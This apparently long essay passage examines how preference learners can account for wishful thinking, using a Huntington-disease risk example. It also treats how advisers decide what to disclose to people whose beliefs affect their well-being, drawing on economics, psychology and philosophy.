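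Augias and Barreto apply their rule to a health agency that promotes a preventive treatment. In one set of numbers they use, the illness lowers a person's payoff by 2, the treatment lowers it by 0.5 and works 80% of the time, and the risk of infection is either 10% or 90%. By their formulas, someone with accurate beliefs accepts the treatment once the chance that the risk is 90% passes 27%. A wishful thinker with a ρ of 2 accepts it only once that chance passes 69%.

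Suppose that chance is 60% based on the evidence, and she refuses. A learner that assumed her beliefs were accurate would calculate that she values avoiding the illness at less than 1.08, about half the true figure.

The learner can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the woman at risk of Huntington disease can take a drug without a test, at a cost of 1 in effort, and that the drug removes 60% of the harm if she carries the gene. Her ρ is again 0.139. The table shows what she does, and what someone with accurate beliefs would do, for three sizes of harm:

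| Harm from the disease | Accurate beliefs | Wishful thinker | Risk the wishful thinker believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuses | Refuses | 40% |
| 10 | Takes the drug | Takes the drug | 36% |
| 40 | Takes the drug | Refuses | 0.4% |

When the harm is 3, neither person thinks the drug is worth the effort. When it is 40, the wishful thinker is so frightened of the disease that she convinces herself she is almost certainly healthy, and so sees no need for the drug. She refuses it in both cases, so a learner could mistake her terror for indifference. If a drug removed all the harm, she would have no reason to deny that she might be ill, and by the same formula she would take it.

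The last row may be wrong. The rule implies that beliefs shift more as the stakes rise, but larger losses did not significantly increase wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. If people deceive themselves only as far as unclear evidence allows, the woman's estimate would not fall to 0.4% no matter how frightened she was. A learner should therefore also estimate the link between reward and belief.

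### Learners that allow for bias

A preference learner must assume something about how people choose, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that without such an assumption, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Researchers have tried several different assumptions.

The learner built by Evans and colleagues models temptation as well as false beliefs. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The learner assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because the pattern fits someone who gives in when she walks past the doughnuts. People who judged similar episodes also favoured explanations based on temptation.

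The learner can also link beliefs to desires after it has seen some behaviour, as in the example of the closed noodle shop. A motivated belief adds another link, because liking noodles would itself make someone more likely to think the shop is open. The model's independent priors leave out this link.

Another approach is to let the learner discover the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that attributed this to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, when the student was just too optimistic about how long the paper would take.

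Researchers trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn goals into actions, then used it to infer goals from actions. They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goals the method inferred. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people, the methods that learned the bias earned 86 to 90% of the maximum reward. With the same network, a method that assumed people choose noisily earned 80%, and one that assumed they choose perfectly earned 67%.

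However, the network itself was imprecise. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact model earned 98%, while the learned models earned about 87%.

None of these simulated people was a wishful thinker. The "overconfident" ones exaggerated the chance of whatever was already most likely, whether or not they wanted it. The network takes the person's goals as input, so in principle it could learn that goals affect beliefs. But the method assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and Buser and colleagues found that a tendency to favour good news did not reliably carry over from one task to another.

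### A simulated optimist

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) contains the closest thing to a learner for wishful thinkers. It simulates people with various biases, including an optimist who multiplies the true probability of each next step by exp(ω × (reward + future value)). This is the same kind of rule as Augias and Barreto's, with ω in place of ρ, so the optimist's beliefs depend on her reward function.

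In the main test, the learner had to infer which of 64 reward functions a simulated person had, in 20 randomly generated problems. When the learner was given the person's exact bias, it often did better than with a perfectly rational person. After 30 steps, an optimist with an ω of about 3.2 gave the best results.

Another of their simulations shows how a bias can help a preference learner. A person on slippery ice can reach two prizes, but there is a hole nearby. In some positions, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her move doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist in the same position expects to avoid the hole and heads for the prize she prefers, so the learner can infer which one it is.

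The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even if its strength was wrong. This is encouraging for attempts to model wishful thinking, because nobody is likely to know a real person's ω precisely.

These results come from simulations. The optimist is too hopeful about what will happen after she acts, while the woman at risk is too hopeful about whether she already has a gene. Unlike the woman, the optimist also gets no pleasure from her beliefs. A learner built on this model might estimate B correctly and still treat correcting the woman's estimate as harmless, because the model leaves out the comfort she gets from it.

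In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) study the related problem of measuring traits such as "optimism in beliefs" from behaviour. They separate how a person turns observations into beliefs from how she turns beliefs into actions. In their main example, she forms beliefs and acts in the ways that together maximise her reward minus a penalty for processing information. Her biases can therefore depend on what she wants, but they come from limited mental capacity rather than a wish for comfort.

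A brief search found no preference learner that combines beliefs shaped by a person's wishes with utility from the beliefs themselves.

### Asking about outcomes instead of watching actions

A learner may not need to model the woman's beliefs if it can ask questions whose answers don't depend on them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people who compare two short sequences of events, such as two paths a robot might take across a grid towards treasure. If someone wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, she may prefer the path that goes left. A learner that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that she values being on the left.

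They instead score each sequence as

sum of the rewards along the way + V(final state)

V is how well the person expects things to go from there, and it may be wrong. The learner estimates the rewards and V separately, so the person's false hopes go into V. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one of them believed it could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same goal from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

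The learner made faster progress when both sequences ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. For the woman at risk, the learner could describe two complete lives, one in which a carrier gets the treatment and one in which she doesn't, and ask the woman which is better. Because both lives are complete, her hopes for the future can't affect the comparison. The method doesn't require her beliefs to be independent of her wishes, as long as she judges both lives by the same beliefs.

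The method assumes that the woman's reward depends only on what the stories describe. Suppose the treated carrier spends 20 years knowing that she has the gene, and the stories don't mention this. If the woman imagines those years of dread and rates the story lower because of them, the learner will underestimate the treatment's value. It could avoid this by stating in each story what the carrier believed and when. Marklund and Van Roy expect that their method can be extended beyond rewards for observed states, but they have not done so.

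Methods that rely on people learning from experience are less suitable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their results for two kinds of people: those whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, and those whose estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. A woman who refuses the test may be neither. Even for people whose average loss shrinks, a preference learner can in general identify only their favourite option, because someone who always picks the same option might be indifferent between all of them or might hate the rest.

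### Observations that would separate the explanations

A learner that can do more than watch has several ways to find out why the woman refuses the test. The table lists wishful thinking as a separate explanation because someone can dislike knowing the result without underestimating her risk.

| Observation | Accurate beliefs | Honest mistake | Dislikes knowing | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
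| The treatment improves | Takes the test once B passes 2 | Takes it once B passes 20 | Takes it once B passes 7 | Her estimate of her own risk may also rise |
| Someone offers her a leaflet on inheritance | Learns nothing new | Corrects her estimate | Learns nothing new | Avoids it or finds reasons to doubt it |
| Someone pays her for an accurate estimate of her risk | Says 50% | Says 5% | Says 50% | Gives a low figure, perhaps less low for a large prize |
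| Someone asks about a stranger in the same position | Says 50% | Says 5% | Says 50% | Says 50% |

The question about a stranger is the best way to tell wishful thinking from an honest mistake. Someone who misunderstands inheritance will get everyone's risk wrong, while a wishful thinker has no reason to distort a stranger's. The stranger should be the woman's age and, like her, have no symptoms, or she could reasonably give a different figure. The question could still fail if she guesses its purpose and lowers her estimate for the stranger to protect her estimate for herself.

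Her advice to the stranger is harder to interpret than her estimate. If she says the stranger should take the test, she may be a wishful thinker who sees other people's risks clearly. Or she may dislike knowing the result and have forgotten that the stranger might too.

The leaflet helps to tell an honest mistake from a dislike of knowing. When B is 5, the noise model gives her an 18% chance of refusing again after reading and believing the leaflet if she had made an honest mistake, and a 73% chance if she dislikes knowing. A second refusal therefore raises the odds of a dislike of knowing over an honest mistake about fourfold, whereas the first barely changed them.

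The learner can offer the drug without the test to distinguish a woman who dislikes knowing from one who has accurate beliefs and little interest in the treatment. The woman who dislikes knowing accepts the drug if B is above 2, while the other still refuses.

Some of these checks could hurt her. If her low estimate lets her sleep, the leaflet might raise it before the learner has found out how much the low one mattered to her. Asking about a stranger's risk is gentler, though it may also make her think about her own.

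## Errors to correct or preferences to respect

Even a gentle question about a stranger's risk could disturb the woman's peace of mind, so a preference learner needs some idea of how much she values it. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether flattering and hopeful beliefs improve people's lives.

### Whether comforting beliefs leave people better off

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought that a healthy mind sees reality accurately. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that healthy people have "positive illusions": they think too well of themselves, overrate their control over events and expect too much of the future. People with moderate depression or low self-esteem tended to have more balanced views, and their opinions of themselves were closer to what observers thought of them. Taylor and Brown concluded that illusions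 help people be happy, care about others and do productive work.

Some of Taylor and Brown's evidence was weak. They treated the fact that most people rate themselves above average, as Svenson's drivers did, as a sign of illusion, but Benoît and Dubra later showed that people who reason correctly can give such answers. Being happy may also make people think well of themselves, rather than the other way round. Replication Index's *Self-Enhancement* adds that most studies of the benefits relied on people's ratings of their own well-being, so someone who describes everything about herself in glowing terms will seem both deluded and happy. Colvin and Block published a long critique in 1994, and Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that some researchers had misunderstood how to apply the theory.

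Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues later pooled almost 300 studies with more than 120,000 participants. People with inflated opinions of themselves reported higher well-being (a correlation of 0.18), and other people judged them to be better off (0.12). In ten studies that followed people over time, inflated self-opinions predicted later well-being after the researchers controlled for the initial link.

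Dufner and colleagues also found a flaw in some studies that had reached the opposite conclusion. In these studies, researchers measured self-enhancement by subtracting acquaintances' ratings of a person from her rating of herself, then asked acquaintances how well adjusted she was. Suppose two women both rate themselves 7 out of 10. Acquaintances rate the popular one 8 and the unpopular one 4, and because they dislike the unpopular one, they also judge her to be badly adjusted. It then looks as if she overrates herself and is worse off for it, even if her 7 was fair. When mental health experts were the judges, the correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment was −0.20 in studies with this flaw and 0.25 in studies without it.

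Even so, the falsehood itself may do no good. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared several explanations using 2,823 people's opinions of their own reasoning or vocabulary and their scores on matching tests. In most cases, how highly people thought of themselves best predicted their adjustment, regardless of their test scores. If a high opinion of oneself causes well-being, only less able people would need to overestimate themselves to benefit.

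The woman at risk of Huntington disease is wrong about her future rather than her abilities, and the evidence on that kind of optimism is less favourable. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (De Meza and Dawson, 2020) used 18 yearly rounds of a survey of 1,601 British adults. Each year, people said whether they expected their finances to be better, worse or about the same in a year, and a year later they said what had happened. Averaging the errors over many years helps separate habitual optimists from people who had bad luck. Among people with similar financial outcomes, life satisfaction was 13.5% lower for the most optimistic than for realists, and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic.

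Their results for psychological distress leave some room for mild optimism. If e is a person's average error, the estimated change in distress compared with a perfect realist is

−1.16e + 2.12e²

An e of 1 means being one step too hopeful every year, for example by expecting to be better off but staying the same. Distress is lowest at an e of about 0.27, or one step too hopeful roughly one year in four. Brunnermeier and Parker's argument about small biases predicts this pattern, but that much optimism lowers distress by only 0.16 points on a 36-point scale. An e of 1 raises it by almost a full point.

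De Meza and Dawson could not establish that the errors caused the unhappiness. They controlled for education, income and personality, but not for cognitive ability. In *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, Dawson (2023) studied 36,312 people in a later survey and found that those with the highest cognitive ability were 34.8% less likely to be too optimistic about their finances than those with the lowest. Many financial optimists may therefore have made honest mistakes, and whatever made forecasting hard for them could have made other parts of their lives hard too.

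In *Hope and the Life Course*, Graham and Mujcic (2025) followed about 25,000 Australians over 14 years. Hopeful people went on to have better health, education and employment, and they recovered faster from bad events. But the survey measured hope by asking how often people had felt hopeless in the past four weeks, and 69% answered "none of the time". People with good prospects have little reason to feel hopeless, so the study doesn't show whether false hope helps.

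PsyPost's *Pessimism about the future may lead to longer, healthier life, research finds* describes a study that compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with their actual satisfaction five years later, and with later disability and death. The researchers warned that illness or personal losses might explain the results. They also thought unrealistic optimism could still comfort people facing something unavoidable, such as a terminal disease. The woman's situation resembles that case as long as Huntington disease has no cure. If an effective treatment appeared, her optimism could do her much more harm.

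### The case for correcting the belief

The woman could not defend the low estimate, even if it makes her happier. If she realised that she believed "one in ten" because she was frightened, she would lose her reason for believing it. Bénabou and Tirole likewise argue that self-deception in general works only if the person cannot see too clearly what she is doing. It is hard to call a belief her choice if she would give it up on learning where it came from.

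But people can be glad of things that depend on their not knowing. A surprise party works only if nobody tells the guest of honour, and she may be grateful afterwards for the secrecy. The woman's belief also depends on ignorance, but that doesn't settle whether she would approve of being kept comfortable in this way, which is what matters.

The harm to her other goals is a stronger reason to correct her. She may want to support her children through university as well as sleep at night. If she plans for a long career, saves nothing and falls ill at 45, her comforting belief will have harmed her children too.

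Informed-preference theories turn this into a general rule. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist John Harsanyi, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the ones he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi thinks this is the one that should count in ethics and in economists' judgments of welfare. Where the future is uncertain, he would use probabilities based on the best information available. For the woman, that probability is 0.5, which would lead her to prefer early retirement to an unprotected long career.

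The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, also a philosopher, developed the related view that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of herself would want her actual, less informed self to want.

In Railton's version, the woman's informed self would know the result of the gene test, how she would react to it and whether anyone could treat her. If the result was bad and nothing could be done, the informed self might want her to save more money but never to find out why. So even under a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything, it can be better for someone not to know.

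False comfort can also harm other people. Golman and colleagues give the example of someone who avoids a test for an infectious disease and passes the disease on. Bénabou showed in his 2013 model of groupthink that people who share an illusion may make it harder for one another to face the facts.

Suppose two partners own a firm that is in trouble (the numbers are invented). If a partner faces the truth, she acts sensibly but feels dread equal to half her expected loss. If she denies it, she feels no dread but loses an extra 3 through bad decisions. A sensible partner on the other side keeps her basic loss to 2, while a partner in denial raises it to 10. Her total loss, including dread, is then:

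| | Other partner faces the truth | Other partner is in denial |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the truth | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| She is in denial | 2 + 3 = 5 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

She does best by matching her partner, whether that means facing the truth or denying it. Two realists lose 3 each and two deniers lose 13 each, yet neither denier would gain by becoming a realist alone. Bénabou finds more generally that denial spreads when it harms other people, because it makes the truth more painful for them. Denial that benefits others makes the truth easier for them to face, so it tends not to spread.

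Motivated beliefs may contribute to housing bubbles. Bénabou and Tirole cite Case and Shiller's surveys of homeowners during the booms of 1988 and 2003. Both times, 90% expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years. On average, respondents expected their own homes to gain 9 to 15% a year for ten years, which would multiply the price by between 2.4 and 4. Some of this optimism could be an honest mistake, since people often assume that recent trends will continue. Either way, a system that advised thousands of buyers would have an added reason to correct their expectations, because those expectations affect other people too.

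### The case for leaving it alone

Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure and distress people get from their beliefs should count toward their welfare. They note that some people at risk of genetic disease may live happily until symptoms or a test result force them to face it. A learner that corrected every false belief would give this happiness no weight.

In the optimal expectations model, a false belief can increase a person's well-being. Brunnermeier and Parker calculate well-being with the true probabilities, rather than relying only on the person's own beliefs about how well her life will go. In the earlier example, the woman's well-being was 7 with her false belief and 6 with an accurate one.

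A defender of informed preferences could reply that pleasure based on a mistake shouldn't count in full. Harsanyi himself doesn't dismiss it. He would let the person's own informed preferences decide how much weight it gets, and presumes that they would give it less weight than pleasure based on the facts. The woman looks forward to 9 from her long career. The true odds would justify 5 of that, and the other 4 come from her error. If d is the weight on pleasure from error, her well-being is

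½ × (5 + 4d) + ½ × 5 = 5 + 2d

This is more than 6 if d is above one half, that is, if she would weight false comfort more than half as heavily as true comfort. In that case, she is better off with the false belief.

When the stakes are larger, the better choice may not depend on d. In the earlier example where falling ill without savings is worth −10, the 8 she expects from the long career comes entirely from her error. Her well-being from that career is only 4d, which is less than the 6 from early retirement even if false comfort counts in full.

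Medical ethics offers a different argument for respect, because it protects the choice not to know without requiring that ignorance be good for the patient. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles patients to know what doctors have learned about their health, but also requires doctors to respect a wish not to be told. It allows exceptions in the patient's interests. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, adopted the same year, supports the same choice for genetic tests.

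This right is hard to protect within families. If the woman's adult daughter takes the test and learns that she inherited the gene from her mother's side, the woman must carry it too. The daughter's right to know then conflicts with her mother's right not to know. The right not to know also covers only what people tell the woman, so it doesn't oblige anyone who manages her money to act as if her risk were one in ten.

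Economists also have reason to be wary of overriding choices. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare when people choose inconsistently. Under it, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x in some circumstances and y in others, her choices don't rank the two. An economist may disregard some of her choices, but only with independent evidence that something went wrong when she made them, such as a misunderstanding of the options, and not just because they seem like bad choices.

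Suppose the woman puts a stranger's risk at 50% and her own at 10%, although she knows of no relevant difference between them. This discrepancy is independent evidence against her career plan, which depends on the 10%. It isn't necessarily evidence against her refusal to take the test, because someone who knows the odds may still not want to find out. But if she refuses only because she is sure she is healthy and thinks the test would waste her time, the same error undermines both choices. A learner therefore has to judge the plan and the refusal separately.

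### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether pleasant beliefs are enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Similarly, Harsanyi argues that people want love, success and respect, not merely the illusion of having them.

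Surveys support Nozick's prediction, but they also suggest that some people refuse for other reasons. When Dan Weijers put a version of the original question to students, about five in six refused. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they had lived in a machine all along and could now leave. If people cared above all about reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. About half chose to stay, whether they were told nothing about their real life or told that it was a life of wealth. Nearly nine in ten stayed when told they would wake up in prison. Many people who refuse to plug in may therefore be attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real.

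Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a less drastic option, a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. About three in ten of their participants would plug into the machine, but about half would take the pill. The woman's low estimate is more like the pill, because it makes one part of her life more comfortable and leaves the rest in contact with reality.

It is also unclear how far to trust people's refusals. False beliefs usually lead to bad decisions, which is one of Harsanyi's reasons for wanting the truth. Inside the machine, false beliefs do no practical harm, but people may be unable to set aside a lifetime of learning that illusions are dangerous. Harsanyi notes elsewhere that people carry habits into situations that only resemble the ones where they learned them.

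*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi should have gone further, because the reasoning that excludes mistaken preferences also implies that happiness is what ultimately matters. A wish for the truth would then count only if it made people happier. This is hard to accept in the case of Sigmund Freud. Harsanyi recounts that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness, even though he knew what they would do for him, because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly.

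The machine is a poor guide to the woman's case for two reasons. Her false belief affects her savings and her family, whereas the machine takes care of its users. People who plug in also know they are choosing an illusion, and she never made that choice. Still, the surveys suggest that people differ widely in how much comfort they would give up for the truth, so a learner shouldn't assume how much she would give up.

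### Respecting her silence while planning with the true odds

A middle position treats the refusal and the plan differently. An assistant that manages the woman's savings would respect her wish not to be told her result, but use a risk of 0.5 when making decisions for her.

Suppose it could put extra money aside each month, so that her long career would be worth 9 if she is healthy and 5 if she carries the gene. The last column gives her well-being in Brunnermeier and Parker's model if she still believes her risk is 0.1 and false comfort gets full weight.

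| Plan | Value if healthy | Value if a carrier | True average | What she looks forward to | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early retirement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long career | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Long career with extra savings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

Of the three plans, the extra savings give her the highest well-being and let her keep her hopeful belief. They also have the highest true average, so they are the best plan even if false comfort counts for nothing.

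If the assistant asked, though, she would turn down the extra savings. At a risk of 0.1, she expects 9 without them and only 8.6 with them. They seem worthwhile only to someone who puts her risk above one in six. To avoid secretly overruling her, the assistant therefore needs more general permission, such as an instruction to use whatever odds it thinks are right and not to tell her what they are. She can give that instruction while feeling sure that she is healthy, much as people let a fund manager invest their money without hearing every forecast.

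Some fertility clinics already help people at risk of Huntington disease in a similar way. A woman whose father has the disease inherited one copy of the relevant stretch of chromosome from him and one from her healthy mother, and each of her embryos gets one of the two. In exclusion testing, the clinic uses only embryos with her mother's copy. Her child will not inherit the disease, and nobody learns whether she carries the mutation. The drawback is that the clinic rejects about half of her embryos even if she didn't inherit the mutation.

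A clinic can avoid that waste by testing the embryos for the faulty gene itself and keeping the results from her. But if every embryo had the gene, the clinic would have nothing to implant, and she could guess why. To keep the secret, it would have to stage a false transfer. If the clinic found the gene in none of her embryos over several rounds, it would probably know she was healthy and would still have to let her pay for treatment she didn't need.

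An assistant that knew her result would have the same difficulty. Suppose it moved money into savings only for carriers. A woman who understood this policy would learn her result from her bank statement. If the assistant also moved money for half of the non-carriers, then out of 100 people at risk, 50 carriers and 25 non-carriers would see their savings change. A woman who saw the change would raise her estimate of her risk from one half to two thirds, and a woman who saw no change would know she was healthy. The assistant could hide the result completely only by treating everyone at risk alike, and then it couldn't use the result. The middle position therefore works best when the assistant knows her odds but not her result.

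It also depends on someone else making the decision. An assistant can set a savings rate, but it cannot decide for her whether to have a child or change careers. She will make those decisions using her own estimate, even if her pension is based on accurate figures.

Treatment is the hardest case. Suppose, as before, that the woman knows her risk is 0.5 but dislikes knowing the result, that a drug is worth B to a carrier, and that either the test or taking the drug without one costs her 1 in effort. If the drug is harmless to people without the gene, she can take it untested and the middle position works. Now suppose that it lowers a healthy person's utility by 10:

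- Taking the drug without a test is worth 0.5B − 5 − 1 = 0.5B − 6.
- Taking the test, and the drug only if she needs it, is worth 0.5B − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5B − 3.5.

The 2.5 is again her average distress from knowing the result. Testing is now always better than taking the drug blind, but she would learn from a prescription that she is a carrier. When B is 5, both options leave her worse off than doing nothing, so the assistant can respect her wish not to know without depriving her of anything. When B is 10, the test is worth 1.5 to her even after counting the distress, but the assistant cannot get her that benefit while keeping the result from her. If she asked not to know when the disease was untreatable, the assistant also could not safely assume that she still feels that way now that a treatment could help her.

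## What an honest adviser who cares about feelings would disclose

An assistant that knew the woman's test result would have to decide what to tell her. Economists have studied the same decision for a doctor. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs affect her well-being. They showed that the expert cannot work this out from a utility function inferred from her choices in the standard way.

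*Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) helps explain why. In its model, when people with anticipatory utility decide for themselves, the plan with the best expected outcome is also the most pleasant to look forward to. A woman who cares mostly about her feelings therefore makes the same choices as a woman who cares only about outcomes. But a doctor who knows more than they do could please the first woman with false hope, which would do nothing for the second. A preference learner that had data only on the choices the women made for themselves could not distinguish them for the doctor.

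### Honest news cannot change the average belief

Suppose 100 women, each with a 50% risk of carrying a gene, take an imperfect test for it. The test reports "low risk" for 40 of the 50 non-carriers and 10 of the 50 carriers, and "high risk" for everyone else. A woman who hears "low risk" should put her risk at 10 in 50, or 20%, and one who hears "high risk" should put hers at 80%. Half the women get each result, so their average belief is still 50%.

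The same holds for any message, as long as the listener follows Bayes' rule and knows when the adviser would send it:

Σ P(message) × P(carrier | message) = P(carrier)

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, build a general theory of disclosure on the constraint that an honest adviser cannot shift the average of people's beliefs. If a spread of beliefs keeps that average, some honest test will produce it, so the adviser can choose how far apart people's beliefs end up.

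The table applies this to the three versions of V(p) from the discussion of free information. It shows only average feelings and leaves out any help with planning. The lie is to tell all 100 women that they don't have the gene.

| V(p) | Silence | Imperfect test | Exact test | A lie they believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10p² | −2.5 | −3.4 | −5 | 0 |
| −10p | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −10√p | −7.1 | −6.7 | −5 | 0 |

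With −10p, an honest adviser can gain nothing, while the lie gains 5. With −10p², an honest adviser can do no better than stay silent. With −10√p, an exact test helps, but the lie still gains more.

The lie does best in every row because it moves the average belief from 50% to 0%. Like the lie about the boiler, it works only on people who don't know the adviser's policy. An adviser can therefore gain from moving the average belief only by deceiving people or by relying on their failure to follow Bayes' rule. A selection of true facts can also deceive someone who doesn't know how the adviser chose them.

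### When silence gives the news away

A kind adviser who tries to share only good news can end up revealing the bad news too. Suppose a doctor can prove to each patient what the patient's risk is, and it is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. If the doctor never said anything, patients would estimate their risk at 50%, so she has a reason to reassure those at 10% and 30%. But then silence means 50%, 70% or 90%, which average 70%, so she has a reason to tell the patients at 50% too. That leaves 70% and 90%, which average 80%, so she also tells those at 70%. Only the patients at 90% hear nothing, and they can infer their risk from her silence.

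Caplin and Leahy had proved a similar result for two possible states, and Kőszegi extended it to a continuous range. He also showed that silence can hide bad news if the doctor may have nothing to report.

Suppose the adviser has seen the gene tests of only half the 100 women, and cannot prove that she hasn't seen the others. She reassures the 25 non-carriers whose tests she has seen and says nothing to the 25 carriers. The remaining 50 women also hear nothing. Of the 75 women who hear nothing, 50 are carriers, so each of the 75 puts her chance of being a carrier at two thirds.

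With V = −10p², a carrier whose result the doctor hides feels −4.4 instead of −10. But the average across all 100 women is −3.3, worse than the −2.5 they would feel if the doctor told nobody anything. Each reassurance helps the woman who gets it but makes silence more worrying for the rest. If only feelings matter, the doctor does better to promise in advance not to discuss results, and to keep that promise even when the news is good.

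The law can help make such a policy credible. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that when patients have a right to see their lab results, a doctor cannot hide bad ones and can only decide beforehand which tests to order.

Silence is also harder to justify when a patient needs the information to act. In Kőszegi's model, an adviser may share good news, hide mediocre news and reveal very bad news. For example, a manager might keep minor doubts about a project from her team, but tell them bluntly if it is about to fail.

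Real listeners may be less suspicious than this theory assumes. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants interpreted messages from senders who could withhold information. Participants were less sceptical when scepticism would have meant thinking worse of themselves. Listeners may therefore be least likely to suspect an adviser of withholding bad news when the news is about them.

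### Recommendations that spare people's feelings

Doctors often cannot prove their opinion of a patient's outlook, so patients infer it from what the doctor recommends. Kőszegi gives the example of a cancer patient for whom aggressive treatment makes sense only if there is reasonable hope of survival. If her doctor recommended comfort care, she would conclude that there isn't.

Here is a version with invented numbers for 100 patients:

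| Outlook | Patients | Outcome with aggressive treatment | Outcome with comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Borderline | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Terminal | 40 | −8 | 2 |

Suppose a patient's well-being is half her outcome and half what she looks forward to. If the doctor always recommended the option with the better outcome, patients sent for treatment would look forward to an outcome of 10 and the others to an average of 3. Now take a borderline patient whose outcome would be 4 with treatment and 5 without. Honest advice would give her ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4, while recommending treatment would give her ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so a doctor who cares about her would recommend treatment.

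Patients who understand this discount what they hear. Those sent for treatment now look forward to 8, and those offered comfort care know they are terminal and look forward to 2. The doctor still has a reason to treat borderline patients, since that gives them 6 instead of 3.5. But the average outcome across all 100 patients has fallen from 5.8 to 5.6. Average feelings have fallen by the same amount, because these patients' expectations are correct on average. Kőszegi shows that the advice gets worse as patients' feelings matter more, so a doctor who cares more about feelings makes patients feel worse on average.

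Naive patients, who take every recommendation at face value, do better by this measure. Those sent for treatment expect 10 and the rest expect 3, for an average of 7.2. Their average outcome is still 5.6, but their well-being is 6.4, compared with 5.8 under honest advice. Kőszegi finds more generally that naive listeners are better off than sophisticated ones. The gain comes entirely from false comfort, which adds 0.8 to their well-being. If false comfort gets a weight of d relative to true comfort, as in the discussion of Harsanyi, naive patients' well-being is 5.6 + 0.8d, so they are better off than with honest advice only if d is above one quarter.

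Professional guidelines could restore honest advice by specifying in advance which patients should get which treatment. They are less useful when doctors must rely on judgment that nobody can write down beforehand.

When experts act instead of advising, they may do better to ignore what they know. Suppose commanders withdraw from a city only when their army is weak. Withdrawal then ruins morale, so they defend cities that aren't worth defending, and soldiers who guess why lose heart anyway. Kőszegi argues that a fixed policy of surrendering such cities could be better.

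### Tests that leave room for hope

Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that when a person dislikes information in itself, an adviser who shares her interests never needs to do more than recommend an action. A doctor can advise a patient to change her diet without telling her how likely each possible illness is. Giving only a recommendation wouldn't protect the woman at risk of Huntington disease if it followed from her exact result, because she would learn from "retire early" that she carries the gene.

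A less exact test might help her. Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, point out that a laboratory could mix the blood of two people at risk and test only the mixture. There is a one in four chance of a negative result, which would show that neither person carries the gene. A positive result would mean that at least one of them does, and would raise each person's risk from one half to two thirds.

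The next table uses the earlier values of the woman's two career plans, with V = −10p².

| Test | Her risk afterwards | Value of her plan | Feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Exact | 0% or 100% | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Mixed blood | 0% or 67% | 7 | −3.3 | 3.7 |

The mixed test is better for her than either knowing or not knowing. It produces the same beliefs as the doctor who saw half the results, but nobody has to hide anything. Since no one tests her blood separately, the doctor never knows more than she does and has no bad news to soften.

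Schweizer and Szech prove that the best test never needs more than two possible results, and they identify conditions under which the good result should be certain and the bad one vague. This holds, for example, when people are especially sensitive to small changes in belief near the worst news and the harm from a bad plan depends only on its distance from the best plan. The woman's example doesn't quite meet these conditions, because she has only two plans and her V is a simple curve. A test that left her at either 15% or 65% would give her slightly more than the mixed test (3.73 against 3.67).

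The same design suits people who misjudge probabilities in a common way. To many people, going from a 90% to a 100% chance of being healthy feels like a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 60%. A test that could make them certain they are healthy appeals to them even if the information has no practical use.

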